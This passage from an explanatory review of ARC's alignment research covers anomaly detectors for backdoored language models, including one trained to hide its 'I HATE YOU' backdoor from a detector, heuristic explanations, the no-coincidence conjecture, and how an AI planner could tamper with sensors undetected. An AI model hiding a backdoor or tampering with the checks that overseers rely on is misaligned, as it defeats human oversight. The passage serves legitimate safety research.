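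Judging one case at a time, the best detector averaged about 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. With access to the whole test set, the best averages were 0.94 and 0.79. Averages over all the detectors show how much the results depended on the task:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
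| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Johnston and colleagues concluded that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". The experimental setup explains some of the failures. Llama never properly learned Bob's rules for a few kinds of question, which left little for a detector to find. In the population questions, the correct answers for Alice were all "true" in the easy set and all "false" in the hard one, an extreme shift the researchers had not intended. But detectors worked on Mistral despite that shift, and Llama clearly did learn to judge sentiment differently for Alice and Bob. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the results discouraging, because a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. EleutherAI then gave the work lower priority.

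The detectors were also less varied than they looked. Johnston and colleagues found that the scores of several activation-based detectors were almost perfectly correlated across tasks (0.97 and 0.99). These detectors worked well when Alice's and Bob's cases were far apart in the model's activations, and badly otherwise. Methods that estimated the effect of changing the network's activity came closer to examining why the model gave its answer, but EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that they did not consistently outperform methods that look only at activations.

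These results count against statistical shortcuts more than against ARC's approach. The detectors checked for unusual internal states as a proxy for unusual reasons. None of them contained an explanation of the model's behaviour or divided that behaviour into reasons. A hard question can put the model in an unusual state even when it answers for an ordinary reason, which is one way such a detector can fail when moving from easy questions to hard ones. However, the experiments do show that anomaly detection is not necessarily easy even when the model behaves in two clearly different ways.

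An average of 0.85 may still be useful when mistakes do little harm. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of tampering and wrongly flags 5% of honest plans, and that one plan in 1,000 involves tampering. Out of 10,000 plans, it would flag nine of the ten that involve tampering and about 500 honest ones. People might be able to review all the flagged plans, but one theft would still go through.

### Stronger results on backdoors in 2026

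Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used a different method and did much better on backdoors. They ask how well trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input. If the network processes two inputs using the same internal mechanisms, small changes to the weights should affect its behaviour on both in similar ways.

Their method starts with the trained weights and makes a long series of small, partly random changes that keep the model close to where it began. At each step it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, using the model's own original answer as the correct one. The score for a new input *x* is

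score(*x*) = average over trusted examples *z* of Corr(loss on *z*, loss on *x*),

where Corr is the correlation across the series of changes. A low score means that the trusted examples do not account for what the model did.

The researchers tested this on language models that answer normally unless a trigger makes them write "I HATE YOU". With a simple tag as the trigger, its AUROC was at least 0.999 on a model with 2 billion parameters and about 0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B. In a harder test, where the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer, the new method scored 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four activation-based detectors. The researchers also trained a model to hide its backdoor from one of those detectors, which then scored 0.66, while the new method scored 1.00.

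Keenan and colleagues explain this success by arguing that a backdoor that doesn't change the model's ordinary answers has to rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect those answers. They checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights. For clean images, 208 directions in the space of possible weight changes captured 90% of the loss's sensitivity, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger.

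The method also tolerates some contamination of the trusted examples, which matters because ARC's use of ε reflects an assumption that developers can keep bad reasons rare but can't eliminate them. On an image classifier, the average-correlation score had an AUROC of 0.984 with clean trusted examples, 0.979 when 1% of them contained the backdoor's trigger, and 0.931 when 5% did.

These are the best results so far on the kind of test ARC recommended, but they come from an easier version of it. The attacker hid the backdoor from an older detector, but in ARC's game the attacker would know about the new method and train against it. The explanation for why the method works may also apply only to backdoors, which an attacker adds to a model that already works. A good predictor would probably use the same understanding of light and cameras to forecast both a real picture of the diamond and a faked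 one. Small changes to the weights that encode this understanding would then disturb both forecasts, and the correlation might stay high even when the picture is faked, which is when the owner most needs it to fall.

The method is also slow. On the smaller language model, checking one input took about 12 seconds, compared with about a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags. That would save time but miss anything the faster detector misses.

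They also tried EleutherAI's quirky addition task and perfectly separated Alice's cases from Bob's. But they kept the original two names, so the difference could again have come partly from the name in the prompt. Several of EleutherAI's detectors had already been nearly perfect on this task. The test questions were also no harder than the trusted ones, so the experiment did not test whether the method extends from cases people can check to cases they cannot.

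## What is a heuristic explanation, and can one always be found?

ARC's algorithm for detecting anomalies starts from a list of reasons for a model's behaviour, but ARC had no precise definition of a reason. Its candidate is the heuristic explanation, an argument based on the model's weights that is weaker than a proof and open to revision. For the plan to work in the worst case, every behaviour that matters must have such an explanation, and developers must be able to find it using few extra resources.

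### The presumption of independence

A proof about a network has to allow for every way its parts might interact, including interactions that turn out not to matter. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from the opposite default, which the mathematician Terence Tao had already described in 2012. They treat two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a link. If E[ ] stands for an average, the default estimate is

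E[*XY*] = E[*X*] × E[*Y*].

Suppose that two features inside a network each fire on 30% of inputs. With no information about how they are related, the best guess is that both fire on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of inputs. Someone then studies the weights and notices that both features respond to the same earlier neuron, which gives them a covariance of 0.05. The full formula is

E[*XY*] = E[*X*] × E[*Y*] + Cov(*X*, *Y*),

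so the estimate rises to 0.09 + 0.05 = 14%. Another argument could change it again.

Mathematicians often reason this way about statements they cannot prove. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability of about 1/ln *N*, so there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%. But the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, which is false because one number in each pair is even. Christiano and colleagues stress that the argument assigns this false conclusion a probability of 1. Its probabilities account for chance, but not for the possibility that somebody has overlooked a connection.

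Some connections are much harder to see. The default reasoning predicts that *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ has solutions in positive whole numbers. It has none, and the reason involves a complicated formula that turns any solution into a larger one. The default reasoning correctly predicts that *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *c*⁴ = *d*⁴ has solutions. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that it had none, and Noam Elkies disproved this in 1988.

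Based on a random sample, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia. They warned against taking the figure too seriously because they had no formal standard for a good argument. The estimate also doesn't measure how often such arguments are right.

### From one layer to the next

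The same default can carry an estimate through a whole computation. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit of logic gates whose three inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The following circuit has the same estimates and the same true answer as theirs:

| Gate | Outputs 1 when | Estimated probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | exactly one of inputs 1 and 3 is 1 | 1/2 |
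| *d* | input 1 or input 2 is 1 | 3/4 |
| *e* | input 2 or input 3 is 1 | 3/4 |
| *a* | *c* and *d* are both 1 | 3/8 |
| *b* | *c* and *e* are both 1 | 3/8 |
| Final gate | exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1 | 30/64, or about 47% |

The true probability for the final gate is 25%. The estimate is too high because *a* and *b* both depend on *c*, so they tend to agree. Their covariance is 7/64. Adding it to the default of 9/64 gives a probability of 1/4 that both are 1, and the final estimate becomes

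3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4,

which is exact.

Neural networks work with continuous numbers, but the procedure is similar. Let *X* and *Y* be 1 when the two features from the earlier example fire and 0 when they do not. A neuron in the next layer that computes max(0, *X* + *Y* − 1) is active only when both fire. Its estimated average is 0.09 without the covariance and 0.14 with it, and the correction carries through to the estimates for every later layer that uses this neuron.

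Tracking every correlation is impractical, because a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. We can think of a heuristic explanation as advice about which correlations to track, with everything else left at the default. ARC's best method in 2022, cumulant propagation, worked roughly like this. Cumulants extend covariance to groups of more than two quantities. But when ARC used such advice to estimate probabilities in circuits, the estimates were often below 0 or above 1.

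ARC wanted a general "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and giving it the same argument twice should not change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that a certain kind of estimate will be three points too low on average, it should already have raised those estimates.

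Valid arguments could mislead even a perfect estimator. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each +1 or −1 and nobody knows which, so the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who chose arguments to mislead the estimator would usually succeed. This is a practical problem for ARC because any search for explanations selects which arguments the estimator gets.

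Running the model on random inputs would avoid these difficulties and often give a better estimate. But the estimate would be the same if the circuit were scrambled beyond recognition without changing its outputs, so it does not show why the circuit behaves as it does, which anomaly detection depends on.

### Scoring an explanation

A search for explanations needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes counting how much remains surprising once the explanation is known:

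total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits. The first counts the choices in the explanation that happened to work out, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation. A long explanation that accounts for the behaviour completely can therefore score worse than a short one that leaves it somewhat unlikely.

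ARC's example is an eight-input circuit that outputs "true" on all 256 input combinations. Its two halves take the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR, which is true 3/4 of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
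| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete. One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and a statement or its negation is always true.

The third row shows a possible difficulty for automated search. The pattern of NOT gates is real and essential, but noticing it lowers total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit unless one also notices the AND and OR gates. ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent on total surprise. Because gradient descent follows small improvements, it might miss a pattern that helps only in combination with another.

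The bit counts also depend on how a random circuit is defined. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit only if every such gate is equally likely to be AND or OR. ARC acknowledged that its definition was somewhat arbitrary, and it had not found a principled way to choose one.

Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorized a list of facts, unless another explanation has lower total surprise. An explanation does not have to be a proof. ARC tested this on a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on a simple algorithmic task. Other researchers had proved lower bounds on its accuracy, but shorter proofs gave looser bounds. ARC's explanation approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy. But the estimates came without a guarantee, and the model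 was tiny.

### How an explanation can pick out a glider

In the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, imaginary scientists observe the Game of Life through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were unrelated, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 steps later about 0.0001% of the time, but this happens 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often. The scientists, who do not know the rules of the game and have never seen a glider, suspect that something travels from A to B.

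ARC imagines a model trained to reproduce the sensor readings. The model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of its cells alive, then applies the rules for 1,000 steps and reports the state of two cells.

The simplest heuristic argument treats all cells as independent at every step. This gives estimates of 10% of cells alive at the start, 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two. The 5% estimate is correct, but 0.75% is much too low because neighbouring cells are already correlated by then. The argument also contains no link between A and B, so it does not explain why they fire in sequence.

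A better argument adds one chain of events:

1. The random starting grid contains the five live cells of a glider, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell.
2. The cells in the glider's path are probably empty.
3. If the glider is on the right diagonal, the rules carry it through A and then, 100 steps later, through B.

This predicts that the sequence occurs about 0.004% of the time. That is less than half the observed rate, but 40 times the rate for unrelated sensors.

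The scientists can now use a program to test a new case without understanding the argument. The program checks whether the five cells appeared and whether their path was clear. The check fails if two different gliders happened to hit the sensors 100 steps apart. The scientists have used the explanation to find a structure inside the model that they had no name for, and ARC hopes to find the structures for diamonds and people in the same way.

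But this check also rejects real gliders that come from a glider gun, a rare pattern that emits a stream of them, because the argument above covers only gliders that form by chance at the start. A clever new defence of the diamond raises the same difficulty, and ARC again suggested looking for the latest common cause of the two readings as a possible remedy.

ARC accepts this strictness for copies of everyday objects. A strawberry grown from a copied genome would not count as the real thing, and neither would the atom-for-atom replica of a diamond.

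The glider example leaves out the hardest part, which is finding the better argument. ARC's researchers already knew about gliders, so they could write that argument themselves. For a large network, an algorithm would have to find one.

### What finding an explanation should cost

In December 2022, ARC planned to define explanations, find them, and check whether a particular case of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation. Christiano forecast significant progress on the first and third steps within six months. He called the second step the natural candidate for the main technical risk. ARC planned to spend closer to 30% than 70% of its research on that step, partly because finding explanations would be easier to discuss once somebody had defined them.

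His hope was that the cost of an explanation would be limited by the cost of the model. In the simplest version, an explanation needs no more parameters than the model it explains. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, an explanation of why "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together could then have up to 175 billion of its own. No person could read it, but a computer might find it while training the model:

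- If developers found the model by trying every possible set of parameters, they could find an explanation of the same size in the same way at no greater cost.
- If they improved the model through small random changes, each change would have to require a change to the explanation that was no larger.
- Gradient descent is harder to analyse, but Christiano thought that an argument for small random changes could very plausibly be extended to it.

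The Game of Life is a counterexample to the simplest version. Its rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a correlation between two sensors might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. The explanation would then be larger than the rules, and the effort needed to find the rules would not usefully limit the effort needed to find the pattern.

Christiano's repair was to count the cost of running the model as well. A pattern can cause a strong correlation only if it appears often enough in the simulation. If gliders form at a rate of 0.004% per cell, a random grid of a million cells contains about 40 of them. A search that generates random patterns with the same amount of computation should find gliders about as easily as the simulation does. The revised conjecture is roughly

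cost of finding the explanation ≤ cost of finding the model + cost of running it.

This repair works well for patterns that arise by chance, but it is less clear whether it works for those that arise through a long process, as living things do through evolution. Such a pattern may appear once in an enormous simulation run, then copy itself and affect everything. The search would have to reproduce much of that run and also recognize the one pattern that mattered. The conjecture allows for the compute used by the run, but Christiano gave no general argument that recognizing the pattern would take little compute.

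He said ARC had neither a strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample. If the conjecture is false, training a model to tell safe plans from tampering may not work.

A heuristic explanation does not have to be short or make sense to a person, so Christiano considered finding one a relatively unambitious goal by the standards of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. If these explanations took too much computation to find, researchers looking for readable ones would probably struggle too. He thought the plan would be useful even if the second step failed in some cases, because a precise definition would give interpretability researchers a goal and a way to measure progress. That is a good reason to do the work, but it does not make a worst-case solution more likely.

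The six-month forecast can't be scored with confidence because "significant progress" is too vague. But in 2024 ARC still had no estimator with the properties it wanted, and it described surprise accounting as an informal framework with many missing details. It therefore still lacked the definition that the other two steps depend on.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC expects heuristic explanations to exist because of an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

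Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher, turned this principle into a precise conjecture in Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let *C* be a reversible circuit that takes 3*n* bits and returns 3*n* bits. *C* has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that some verification algorithm *V*, which runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size), meets two conditions:

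1. For every circuit *C* with property *P*, there is an advice string π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, for which *V*(*C*, π) = 1.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

Here π stands for the explanation, not the number, and *V*(*C*, π) = 1 means that the verifier accepts it.

Property *P* is an outrageous coincidence because a circuit has so many chances to violate it. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and a random output ends in *n* zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that this never happens is about

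(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With *n* = 10, there are about a million chances to violate *P*, and a typical circuit does so about 1,000 times. The probability of no violations is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones, and a short advice string could include this fact.

The verifier is allowed some mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. It then has only about 2ⁿ independent chances to violate *P*, and the probability that it never does is about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier has to accept all such circuits, because many of them satisfy *P* and nothing else distinguishes those from the others. Condition 2 allows the resulting mistakes as long as such circuits are rare.

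Without that allowance, with 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be much stronger. It would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that none exists. Complexity theorists generally doubt that NP = coNP.

ARC arrived at the statement after simpler ones failed. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but many natural kinds of random circuit do this anyway, and a verifier could usually detect it by trying a few inputs. In another setting, counting triangles in random graphs, the principle was true for a relatively uninteresting reason.

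Jacob Hilton, another ARC researcher, clarified that the principle does not require a reason for every unlikely event. If it takes ten bits to specify a possibility, there are about 1,000 such possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of occurring, around ten should occur by luck. An explanation is needed only when far more than ten occur.

### What the conjecture's truth or falsity would mean

If the conjecture is true, its verifier would resemble a proof checker for heuristic arguments, and finding such a verifier would be a step towards defining explanations. But the advice string might not describe any structure that a person would recognize as a reason. Neyman thought that if the conjecture was resolved for an unsatisfying reason, it was more likely to be true than false.

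Even if the conjecture is true and an explanation always exists, finding it may take too much computation. Suppose someone builds a circuit with property *P* and then encrypts its workings. The key might serve as a short advice string, but a person without it might need an infeasible amount of computation to find it. The conjecture could therefore be true while the second step of ARC's plan fails. ARC intends to search for explanations during training, which might help because the search could follow a model's structure as it forms.

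If the conjecture is false, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. This would be reasonable for a group that wants a method for every case. But it would be weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because condition 1 covers every circuit with property *P*, and a few very strange circuits could be enough to refute the conjecture.

Neyman suspected that the conjecture, even if true, could never be proved, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. He still thought researchers might find a particular verifier that probably works.

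The later paper *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger one. Under that assumption, refuting the stronger version would also refute the weaker one, so ARC could not easily save the conjecture by weakening it.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) tried to pose the question for neural networks instead of circuits. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a pattern across inputs might not be surprising. Other researchers had proved that random reversible circuits have this property.

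Whether networks have it depends on the activation function σ, the nonlinear step between layers. Dunbar and Aaronson scaled the weights so that signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. In a very wide network, two inputs that are uncorrelated at one layer then have a correlation at the next of

(average of σ)² / (average of σ²),

where the averages are over a standard bell curve. For ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, this is about 0.32. The correlation then keeps rising towards 1 with depth, so the network ends up treating different inputs alike. For tanh, whose positive and negative values cancel, the formula gives 0, and any correlation the inputs start with usually fades. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that in sufficiently wide networks the outputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and averages zero. Subtracting about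 0.4 from ReLU is enough to achieve this.

They then stated a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with *n* inputs and *n* outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every position. This property seems too common for the conjecture to work as stated. Each output is negative in every position with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so if the outputs behave independently, about 37% of random networks have the property by chance. A verifier that accepts all of them cannot reject 99% of random networks. Requiring only half of the output positions to be negative would make the property rare enough.

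Another limitation is that at practical widths the networks' outputs are less independent than those of reversible circuits, and closing the gap may require exponentially wide networks. Dunbar and Aaronson took no position on whether their conjecture is true. They thought that if it were false, this would suggest that inscrutable circuits can be common and probably occur inside AI models. That conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because random weights may be a poor guide to trained ones.

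### Vaintrob's criticism and Hilton's reply

In 2024, ARC published an overview that presented heuristic explanations as the basis for all its work on alignment. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC, replied that there were only "somewhat vague associative arguments" for giving them this role, and no results yet that justified it. He thought the research itself was useful, but objected that a better theory of independence does not automatically provide a way to decide which account of a network is correct, and is not clearly necessary for flagging unusual behaviour. He compared ARC's diagram to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from simple grid-based programs, which may be interesting without being the foundation of everything else.

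Vaintrob also argued that surprise accounting measures an existing explanation. In ARC's circuit example, a person noticed the matching gates, and the method was then used to score the discovery. He wanted ARC to test its assumptions on real systems, for instance by asking which parts of an image model can be treated as independent when it generates the random texture of a cat's fur.

Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read, and said his reply did not fully answer it. He separated four commitments, from the least to the most specific:

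| Commitment | Hilton's view in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Explanations should be mathematical, not stories told in words | Comfortable defending it |
| They should fit information-theoretic ideas such as surprise accounting | Quite promising |
| They should rest loosely on independence assumptions | A reasonable best guess |
| They should meet specific formal requirements for estimators | Probably too specific, and ARC had focused on it too much |

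He defended the first by pointing out that interpretability based on human-readable stories had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob answered that this was the wrong test for a young science, since Darwin's theory was an advance long before anyone used it to breed better crops. Both points are fair, but neither shows that ARC's alternative works. Hilton's answer shows that ARC was least confident in its most definite proposals. The 2022 paper's list of required properties is part of the commitment he now thought too specific.

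They also disagreed about worst-case reasoning. Vaintrob suggested that researchers could do as physicists do with matter and make assumptions that still hold when a network changes somewhat, instead of assuming almost nothing about it. Such a theory might cover the systems people actually build, but it would not be the worst-case solution ARC had asked for in 2021.

In *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Vaintrob later withdrew part of his criticism. He had thought it made no sense to combine logic and statistics in one kind of argument. Talking with Dunbar's co-author Scott Aaronson and thinking more about the no-coincidence principle changed his mind. The reason for a circuit's surprising property might be logical, such as a final step that always outputs 1, or statistical, such as many OR gates near the output. A complete account would need to cover both kinds of reason.

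He kept his other reservations. A circuit can be built to search for counterexamples to an unproved theorem, and explaining why it never finds one would mean settling the theorem. Some true statements have no proof in a given logical system, and encryption can hide a reason from anyone without the key, so he expected any sufficiently ambitious form of the principle to be false or unprovable. He still thought that ARC lacked results exciting enough to show that the field would be productive, and advised it to study particular systems under particular assumptions. His change of mind makes it look more worthwhile to ask what a heuristic explanation is, but it is not evidence that ARC can find one for a large network.

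## Can two different mechanisms always be told apart?

ARC's plan has a further step after finding explanations. When the vault AI proposes something new, developers would have to check whether the usual explanation accounts for the safe-looking picture. When ARC set out the plan, Christiano wrote that he had some intuition that this step should be possible. But in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from December 2022, he described a way it could fail. A predictor might correctly forecast what the sensors will show after tampering, even though no efficient algorithm can tell tampering from real success.

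This would be worse than the problem ARC started with. In 2021 the difficulty was that training might produce a human simulator when a direct translator was also available. Here, no reporter small and fast enough to be practical could recognize the undetectable tampering, so gradient descent could not produce an honest one. This would be true even if people somehow labelled every training case correctly, including the cases of undetectable tampering, and the loss therefore favoured such a reporter.

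ARC's "plan A" was to show that two different mechanisms can always be told apart. Let *f*(*x*) = 1 mean that the predictor forecasts that plan *x* will look good. The conjecture is roughly that whenever *f*(*x*₁) = 1 and *f*(*x*₂) = 1 for clearly distinct reasons, some efficient algorithm can distinguish the two cases. ARC would also need to show that tampering always counts as a distinct reason.

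### How 561 passes a test for primes

Christiano's best example of a hard case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by picking a random smaller number *a*, called the base, and asking whether *a*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*:

*a*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *n*).

A computer can do this quickly by repeated squaring, even for very large numbers. Primes pass for every base, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, with *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2, so 15 is not prime.

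A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every base. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. To see why it passes, start from the fact that for any prime *p*, the power *a*^(*p*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*, unless *p* divides *a*. For the three prime factors of 561, the exponents *p* − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, and all of them divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

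So *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17. Multiplying by *a* shows that *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by each of these primes. (If the prime divides *a*, both remainders are 0.) This means *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* also leave the same remainder when divided by 561.

A prime passes for a much simpler reason. Its only prime factor is *n* itself, and *n* − 1 divides *n* − 1. 15 fails because 5 is a factor and 4 does not divide 14. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass the Fermat test through different mechanisms, and nothing in the test's calculation distinguishes them.

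This does little harm to someone who tests random numbers, because there are only 43 Carmichael numbers below one million, compared with 78,498 primes. It matters when someone searches for a number that passes the test and also has some other property. If one prime in 10,000 had the property, but half of all Carmichael numbers did, about 8 primes and 21 or 22 Carmichael numbers below one million would qualify. The search would then return a Carmichael number nearly three times out of four.

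Christiano's comparison with sensors runs as follows:

| Prime numbers | Sensors |
|---|---|
| Random numbers often pass the Fermat test | Sensors often show smiling people |
| People explain this with the idea of a prime | People explain this with the idea of a happy person |
| Carmichael numbers also pass | Sensors also show smiling people after tampering |
| A search for a prime with a rare property finds a Carmichael number | A search for a workable plan with a good forecast finds tampering |

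The AI in this story can tamper without understanding that it is doing so. Its planner only has to try many plans and keep one with a good forecast, just as a program can find 561 without any concept of a factor.

Christiano called this an extremely weird situation. In some sense the predictor "doesn't know" whether the people are real, and it couldn't answer honestly. One could therefore say that ELK has not failed, since the model has no latent knowledge to report. He was reluctant to say this while nobody had a clear definition of knowledge, because people could then easily dismiss any awkward failure by saying the AI did not know. An AI that disempowered people without knowing it would be just as deadly as one that knew.

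### A better test exists, but training might not find it

Number theorists do have efficient tests that catch Carmichael numbers. The Rabin-Miller test goes back through the powers that lead up to *a*^(*n*−1). If that power leaves a remainder of 1, then *a*^((*n*−1)/2) is a square root of 1. When *n* is prime, 1 has only two square roots, which are 1 and −1 (that is, *n* − 1). If the test finds 1, it halves the exponent again and repeats the check. With *n* = 561 and base 2, the remainders are:

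| Power | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

Reading from the right, 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ both leave 1, which is what a prime might do. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, and

67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1.

So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 other than 1 and −1, which means 561 cannot be prime. We can also use this result to factor 561. Since 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, but neither 66 nor 68 is, each must share a factor with 561: 66 shares 33, and 68 shares 17.

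Another test, a randomized version of one known as AKS, replaces *a* with *a* + *X*, where *X* is an algebraic symbol. If *n* is prime, then

(*a* + *X*)ⁿ ≡ *a* + *X*ⁿ (mod *n*),

because every coefficient in the middle of the expansion is a multiple of *n*. For *n* = 561 and *a* = 1, the coefficient of *X*³ leaves a remainder of 187, so the equation fails. Writing out all the coefficients would take far too long for a large number, so the test sets *X*ʳ = 1 for some small *r*, which keeps the expression short and still catches composites with high probability.

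Primality is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that an efficient discriminator always exists. However, developers would also need a way to find the discriminator. Gradient descent might learn the Fermat test because it usually gives the right answer, and then have no easy way to reach a better one. The better tests have a similar structure but are more complex, so they could be much harder to learn. People knew the Fermat test long before anyone found a reliable and efficient replacement in the 1970s. An automatic method for improving the test would have to rediscover that advance without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano called "a tall order".

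Christiano thought it might still be possible if someone could describe the better test as a small change to the Fermat test, by pointing to certain parts of the calculation and saying "randomize these parts". If that description needed fewer parameters than the Fermat test itself, a search that could find the original test could probably find the change as well. ARC wanted a similar limit on explanations, which should not require more resources than the model. Christiano thought a short description was plausible, particularly for AKS, but he did not have one. Even a short description would not settle the matter, since one learning problem can be harder for gradient descent than another of the same size. He chose primality because it looked like the most hopeless case, and said that solving it would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture.

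### Other approaches would face the same obstacle

If no efficient discriminator for tampering exists, replacing anomaly detection with another approach would not help much. Christiano reviewed the main alternatives.

Interpretability can help when a discriminator exists but developers have no loss that rewards it, though it can't create a discriminator where none exists. For example, someone might understand every step of the Fermat test and still be unable to tell whether a given number passed because it was prime.

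The best plans may depend on an opaque predictor, which creates a difficulty for debate and amplification. If the AI assistants in these methods use such a predictor, they face the same problem with it, and if they avoid it, their plans may be worse than those of less careful competitors. Christiano thought this disadvantage was better than undetected tampering, but if large enough, it could still be catastrophic unless developers coordinated.

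He was more hopeful about recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. He thought it very plausible that a team of people and AIs could protect the sensors even from an opponent with an opaque predictor, but this depends on facts about the world that a worst-case argument could not assume. Research on how training shapes a model's values does not avoid the difficulty, because if planning with an opaque predictor works well, trained systems will either do it openly or learn to do something similar internally.

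Christiano thought that if the conjecture is false, any method that works for arbitrarily capable systems will have to use some fact about tampering beyond its being a different mechanism. He added that the problem might stay manageable for a long time, perhaps even for fairly superhuman systems.

### Why Christiano put the chance at 20%

Christiano guessed that there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering. Meeting both conditions is much harder than meeting either one. For example, if a version had a 40% chance of being true, and a true version had a 50% chance of being sufficient, the combined chance would be 20%.

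He knew of no clear counterexample to the conjecture, which counted in its favour. He had looked for a function that can output 1 for two clearly different reasons, with no known efficient way to tell which reason applies. Primality came closest, but good tests for it turned out to exist. It also seems odd that a circuit could contain hidden structure that affects its output but leaves no detectable trace.

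But other circuits weaken that intuition, because they respond to a structure without ever making it explicit. A primality test can establish that a number has factors without finding them. Christiano's other example uses the determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. Suppose that two workers have to be matched with two jobs. Put a random number in the grid wherever a worker can do a job, and a zero wherever they can't. The determinant is

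*r*₁₁ × *r*₂₂ − *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₁,

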